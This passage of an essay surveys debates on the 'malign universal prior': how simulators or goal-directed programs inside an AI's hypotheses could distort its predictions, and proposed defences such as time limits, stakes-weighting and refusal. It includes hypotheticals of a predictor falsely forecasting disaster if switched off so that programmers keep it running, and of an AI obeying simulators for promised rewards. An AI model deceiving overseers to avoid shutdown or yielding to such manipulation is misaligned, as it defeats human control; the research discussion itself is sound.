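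For example, all the hypotheses might predict that over the next month the teacher will want a working laboratory and money to run it, but differ on what she will do with them in ten years. The AI would help with both. However, it would learn only the teacher's *instrumental goals*, the things she wants as a means to something else. Another participant thought this was acceptable if people used the AI as a step toward a better one. The approach also fails if the attackers choose a moment within the month, since the AI would detect the disagreement only if the honest hypothesis still had enough weight to be noticed.

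### Limits on length and running time

Designers can also limit the length, memory use and running time of the programs the predictor considers. This makes the predictor computable and preserves some of Solomonoff's guarantee. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) derives the remaining guarantee for a predictor that predicts a yes-or-no label for each input in a series.

The predictor starts by giving equal weight to all programs of, say, 1,000 bits. Simple rules still get more weight than complicated ones. If a rule needs only 300 bits, the other 700 can be anything, so 2^700 of the 2^1,000 programs follow that rule, and together they have a weight of 2^−300. As in Solomonoff's bound, this weight limits how far the predictor can fall behind the rule:

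predictor's total penalty ≤ rule's total penalty + 300 bits.

The same inequality holds for every rule that fits within the limits, with that rule's length in place of 300. Suppose the 300-bit rule gives the correct label a probability of 99 percent each time. Over a million labels, its penalty is about 14,500 bits, so the predictor's penalty can't exceed about 14,800. The bound is useful only if some program within the limits predicts well. Bushnaq says such programs seem to exist for many real problems, but he doesn't know why.

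Two readers of *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* disagreed about whether a bound like this excludes programs that have their own goals and wait for a decisive moment. The figures above support the reader who thought it doesn't. A prediction that gives the truth a probability of one in a million incurs a penalty of 20 bits. Even if the predictor otherwise did exactly as well as the 300-bit rule, the bound would allow 15 such errors, at any time. A false prediction about an option that nobody chooses incurs no penalty. If the AI falsely predicts that switching it off would cause a disaster, and the programmers believe this and leave it on, they never find out that the prediction was wrong.

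The critic said he might pay $400 for a post showing why error bounds exclude these programs. He and the defender of the bound also disagreed about whether the predictor would find such a program. The defender argued that the shortest way to write a program is almost never a general reasoner that works out that program and runs it. The critic answered that in a moderately complex world, a reasoner may well be shorter than a description of the world. He added that scientists judge a theory by its own complexity and ignore the complexity of the approximations they use to get predictions from it. A predictor with a time limit can't do this, because it can run only the approximations.

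Another objection was that real programs can do more than print predictions. They might try to exploit the hardware they run on, and the bound assumes that they can't. The defender claimed only that such a predictor, with encrypted thoughts, pain sensors and a few other patches, wouldn't fail anytime soon, and he wouldn't want to put it in charge of the future.

### Leaving simulators out, or studying them

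A program can't escape a limit on running time by switching to another language, as it can with many other restrictions. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu's awkward version of Python loses its safety feature because the shortest programs switch to ordinary Python. Under a time limit, the steps a program takes in ordinary Python would still count.

A ban on particular content is easier to bypass. Kosoy has used the name "atheist prior" for a prior under which the AI doesn't believe in simulators. But the code for Adversaria, the simulators' universe, includes no description of the simulators who evolve there. To exclude it, designers would need a formal test for whether a program's next output comes from someone who is trying to influence the AI, and they would have to run the program long enough to apply the test. If they made the AI completely certain that it wasn't in a simulation,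 it could never learn that its own developers were testing it in one.

The opposite approach is to find out which simulators are likely and what they would want, which Kosoy calls metacosmology. Designers who knew this might be able to estimate how far simulators were distorting a prediction, and correct for it. One of Wyeth's readers thought this study was hopeless because the simulation hypothesis fits any observation, so we can't infer anything about the simulators' values from it. Wyeth replied that if there were only one universe like Adversaria, Solomonoff induction would predict its values, though this might be difficult in practice. If there were many, their values might still have enough in common to push the AI in one direction.

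Humans can't run Solomonoff induction, and they know of only one civilization. A superintelligent AI could study the question much better, but Yudkowsky wants to keep it away from this subject.

### Whether every gap in a prior can be exploited

In a discussion of Cohen's work, Kosoy proposed a prior that treats the laws of physics differently from the rule that turns physical events into inputs. The laws would come from the universal prior, because they seem to be short but may take a very long time to run. The rule would be a randomly chosen machine with a fixed, usually large, number of internal states, which is fast but may take many bits to describe. Kosoy reasoned that simulators would gain nothing by making their own rule shorter, because the prior already allows for a long one. She hoped for a theorem that two agents in the same universe with roughly the same information would then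 reach similar conclusions.

Christiano had tried something similar and met the same problem as with unpenalized bridges, which can select any program from a universe that runs them all. Kosoy replied that such a selection is improbable. Suppose the program is 20 bits long, which gives it a weight of about one in a million as physics. To select it, the reading rule would need about 20 particular states. In a random machine with 1,000 states, the chance of finding them is roughly 1,000^−20, or 10^−60, so the selection is far less probable than the program itself.

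This answers the objection, but it seems to weaken the original proposal. If 20 particular states are so improbable, a camera whose reading rule needs 30 is at a disadvantage compared with a simulation that needs only 20. Kosoy offered only a sketch, and a full version might avoid this problem.

Christiano saw the proposal as an attempt to write down the right universal prior. He worried more broadly that a prior could be wrong in many other ways, such as in its choice of programming language, and that an attacker might exploit any error the designers left. He granted that they might only need to get close enough, but still found the approach scary.

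Kosoy answered that attackers can't exploit every bias in an AI's prior. Suppose the prior gives universes built on hexagonal grids a million times too much weight, and the AI actually lives in a universe built on squares. The attackers who benefit evolved in hexagonal universes. Kosoy expects them to share the bias, so they would mostly try to influence AIs in other hexagonal universes. If they thought square universes mattered a millionth as much and divided their efforts accordingly, their reduced effort would cancel the extra weight, and the bias wouldn't help them against this AI.

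Whether they cancel depends on how the attackers choose their targets. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* quotes the rule from Christiano's original post: attackers weight each target by its importance to them times the weight its prior gives their universe. Kosoy's answer concerns the first factor, importance. If the attackers care about all universes equally, that factor doesn't protect the square universe, and the second factor makes an AI with this bias an especially attractive target.

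Christiano preferred an AI that could keep up with its attackers to one whose designers tried to list every flaw in advance. If attackers inside one of the AI's hypotheses noticed that certain decisions were especially important and simulated only those, the AI should also notice that those decisions were important and care more about getting them right. He didn't explain in that exchange how to build such an AI, but he thought designers who couldn't build one would be in trouble for other reasons.

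### Weighing each possibility by what is at stake

Christiano's suggestion concerns what the AI cares about as well as what it believes. Matolcsi, who wrote the story of the manipulated oracle, would keep the AI's probabilities unchanged but have the AI multiply the probability of each possibility by how much depends on its decision if that possibility is true.

Suppose an AI assigns a probability of 0.9 to being in a simulation. Its decision affects 1 unit of value if it is in one and 1,000 units if it isn't.

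| Possibility | Probability | Stakes | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Real | 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 |

The products add up to 100.9, and the real case accounts for 100 of that, or about 99 percent. The AI should therefore choose almost as if it were certain that it wasn't in a simulation. The simulated case would outweigh the real one only if its probability were above 99.9 percent.

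Matolcsi applies this to himself. He thinks it fairly likely that he is in a short simulation, which might end with a message of thanks in the sky. But he wouldn't bet a friend $100 that the message will appear, because money is worthless to him if the simulation is about to end, and he can do some good with it if the world is real.

This rule removes most of the advantage of running simulations that use few resources. If each simulation puts 1 unit at stake and each real case puts 1,000 at stake, simulators need more than 1,000 simulations for every real case before the simulated cases matter more. If each simulation uses roughly as many resources as it puts at stake, the attack uses more than the 1,000 units the simulators hoped to control.

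That calculation treats a unit in the simulators' universe as equal to a unit in ours. Under the universal prior, a universe that takes 10 fewer bits to describe has 1,024 times the weight, which cancels the factor of 1,000. One of Matolcsi's readers similarly objected that nobody can calculate a decision's effects across possible worlds without a prior over them. Matolcsi thinks there may be an objective fact about how real each universe is, while the reader thought the choice of prior was partly arbitrary, as in ethics. Weighting by stakes is therefore a better defense against large numbers of copies than against a distorted prior.

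Simulators can also raise the stakes by promising a reward outside the simulation. If they offer 2,000 units and the AI is 90 percent sure they will pay, the offer is worth 1,800 units, far more than the 100 from the real case. Matolcsi accepts this because he considers a real payment a fair deal rather than a trick.

But the AI can't check whether the promise is genuine, and a rule that multiplies probability by stakes is vulnerable to enormous promises. Under such a rule, a one-in-a-billion chance of gaining 10^15 units is worth a million units. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger talks someone out of his money by promising a vast reward. Limiting how much any outcome can count would prevent it. However, the designers would have to choose the limit, and the AI would then be indifferent between very large goods that people might want it to distinguish.

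Another of Matolcsi's readers proposed changing the oracle's goal to giving accurate answers to its makers in the real universe. How well it predicted anything in a simulation would then not matter to that goal. This would solve the problem in the story, but someone would have to specify which universe is the real one in terms that simulators can't imitate.

### Refusing to be influenced

An AI might also decide in advance that it won't do what simulators want. In the discussion of *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, one reader argued that simulators try to influence an AI's prior only if this would change how the AI acts. In the earlier payoff table, a superintelligence that runs simulations loses 1 unit if the AI doesn't respond. If the superintelligence can predict that the AI will never respond, it has no reason to run simulations, so the AI's refusal makes it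 less likely that the AI is in one. The reader suspected that malign priors were more a problem of bad decision theory than of bad beliefs.

Another participant replied that an agent needs a model of its situation before it can apply any decision theory, and that the model comes from the same prior. To the agent, malign hypotheses are just beliefs about what the world is like, with nothing marking them as malign. He imagined an agent whose model, whose workings it can't see, suddenly predicts that most of its available actions will lead to a loss of 10 billion units. The prediction doesn't mention simulators, so the agent has nothing to refuse. If the agent concludes that someone is manipulating its beliefs, that conclusion is also a belief from the same prior.

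The first reader answered that the agent could compare what would be true if it took the simulation into account with what would be true if it didn't. He couldn't define this comparison formally, and the other participant didn't see what it would mean for an agent to ignore its own model of the world. Both have a point, because they were thinking of different cases. An AI that comes to believe in simulators through an explicit argument, as the oracle did, can identify the step where it should refuse, but it can't do this if its predictions already contain the simulators' influence.

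A simpler version of this policy is to give the AI a causal decision theory, so that it doesn't bargain with anyone beyond its reach. Wyeth suggested that such an agent would make concessions only to the universe it believes it is in. One of his readers objected that the attack would still work. If the agent believes that 99.9 percent of its copies are in simulations where obedience brings a reward, it expects obeying to cause the reward, so it obeys.

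Refusing also means turning down offers that people might welcome, such as a reward for sparing the Earth.

Developers may produce a habit of refusal without intending to. One of Matolcsi's readers pointed out that if an AI took these arguments seriously, anyone could get it to say racial slurs by promising it infinite resources outside the simulation. The reader expected companies to train this out of their language models long before AIs exceeded human abilities, leaving later AIs strongly biased against such reasoning. This seems plausible for offers that users type in. It is less clear that the habit would carry over to an AI that reached the same conclusion on its own, because the training would have penalized giving in to users.
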